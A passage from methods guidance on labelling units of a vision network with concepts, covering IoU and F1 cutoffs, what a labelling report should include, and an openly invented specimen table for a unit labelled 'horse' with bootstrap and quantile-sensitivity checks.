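A cutoff is meaningful only when the score it applies to is specified. F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores rank concepts in the same order, but an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077. "Precision" and "recall" also swap meanings depending on whether a researcher treats the concept as a prediction of the unit's activation or the activation as a prediction of the concept, so printing the formula is safer.

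### What to report about a label

A useful report lets someone else repeat the labelling and see how easily the result changes. It should give:

- the source and number of images, and the base rate of the chosen concept
- the vocabulary, and whether people or a model marked the concepts
- the quantile, whether it applies to the dataset or to each image, and the resulting activation threshold
- the matching score, with its formula, and the cutoff
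- the best concept and the runner-up, with both scores
- how often the label came first in a bootstrap
- the best concept at other reasonable settings
- the result on a second image collection

The next two tables are a specimen for an invented unit in a network trained on scenes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | 88, last convolutional layer |
| Images | Collection A: 20,000 photographs of scenes, 2% with horses |
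| Vocabulary | 600 objects and 11 colours, marked by annotators |
| Quantile and threshold | Top 0.5% of positions in the whole collection; activation above 14.2 |
| Score and cutoff | IoU over all images; 0.04 |
| Label | Horse, 0.11 |
| Runner-up | Cow, 0.09 |
| Overlap | 24% of the mask lies on horses; the mask covers 17% of the horse area |
| Bootstrap, 100 resamples | Horse 71, cow 26, other 3 |
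| Best concept by correlation | Horse |
| Second collection | Collection B: 10,000 photographs of objects; horse, 0.19; activation above 15.1 |

| Quantile | Best concept, collection A | Best concept, collection B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | Horse | Horse |
| 0.005 | Horse | Horse |
| 0.01 | Cow | Horse |
| 0.02 | Brown | Grass |

"Horse" is a reasonable label for this unit's strongest responses. It holds on both collections, and the two activation thresholds are similar, so neither collection seems to lack the images that activate the unit most. But the small lead over "cow" and the bootstrap results suggest that "horse, and perhaps other large farm animals" is a safer description. Comparing the unit's activations on horses and cows directly would help settle this. The label should be limited to strong activations, since other concepts fit moderate ones better.

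"Horse" comes first in five of the eight settings, but that share isn't the probability that the label is correct. The researcher chose the settings, and adding other strict quantiles would raise the share without adding evidence. The grid is more useful for finding which choice changes the label, which here is mainly the quantile.

Most of these entries need little extra computation, because the program can apply any number of quantiles, scores and cutoffs to the stored activations. Annotating a second dataset takes the most work. For a layer with hundreds of units, researchers could publish the full entries as a data file and print them only for the units their argument depends on.
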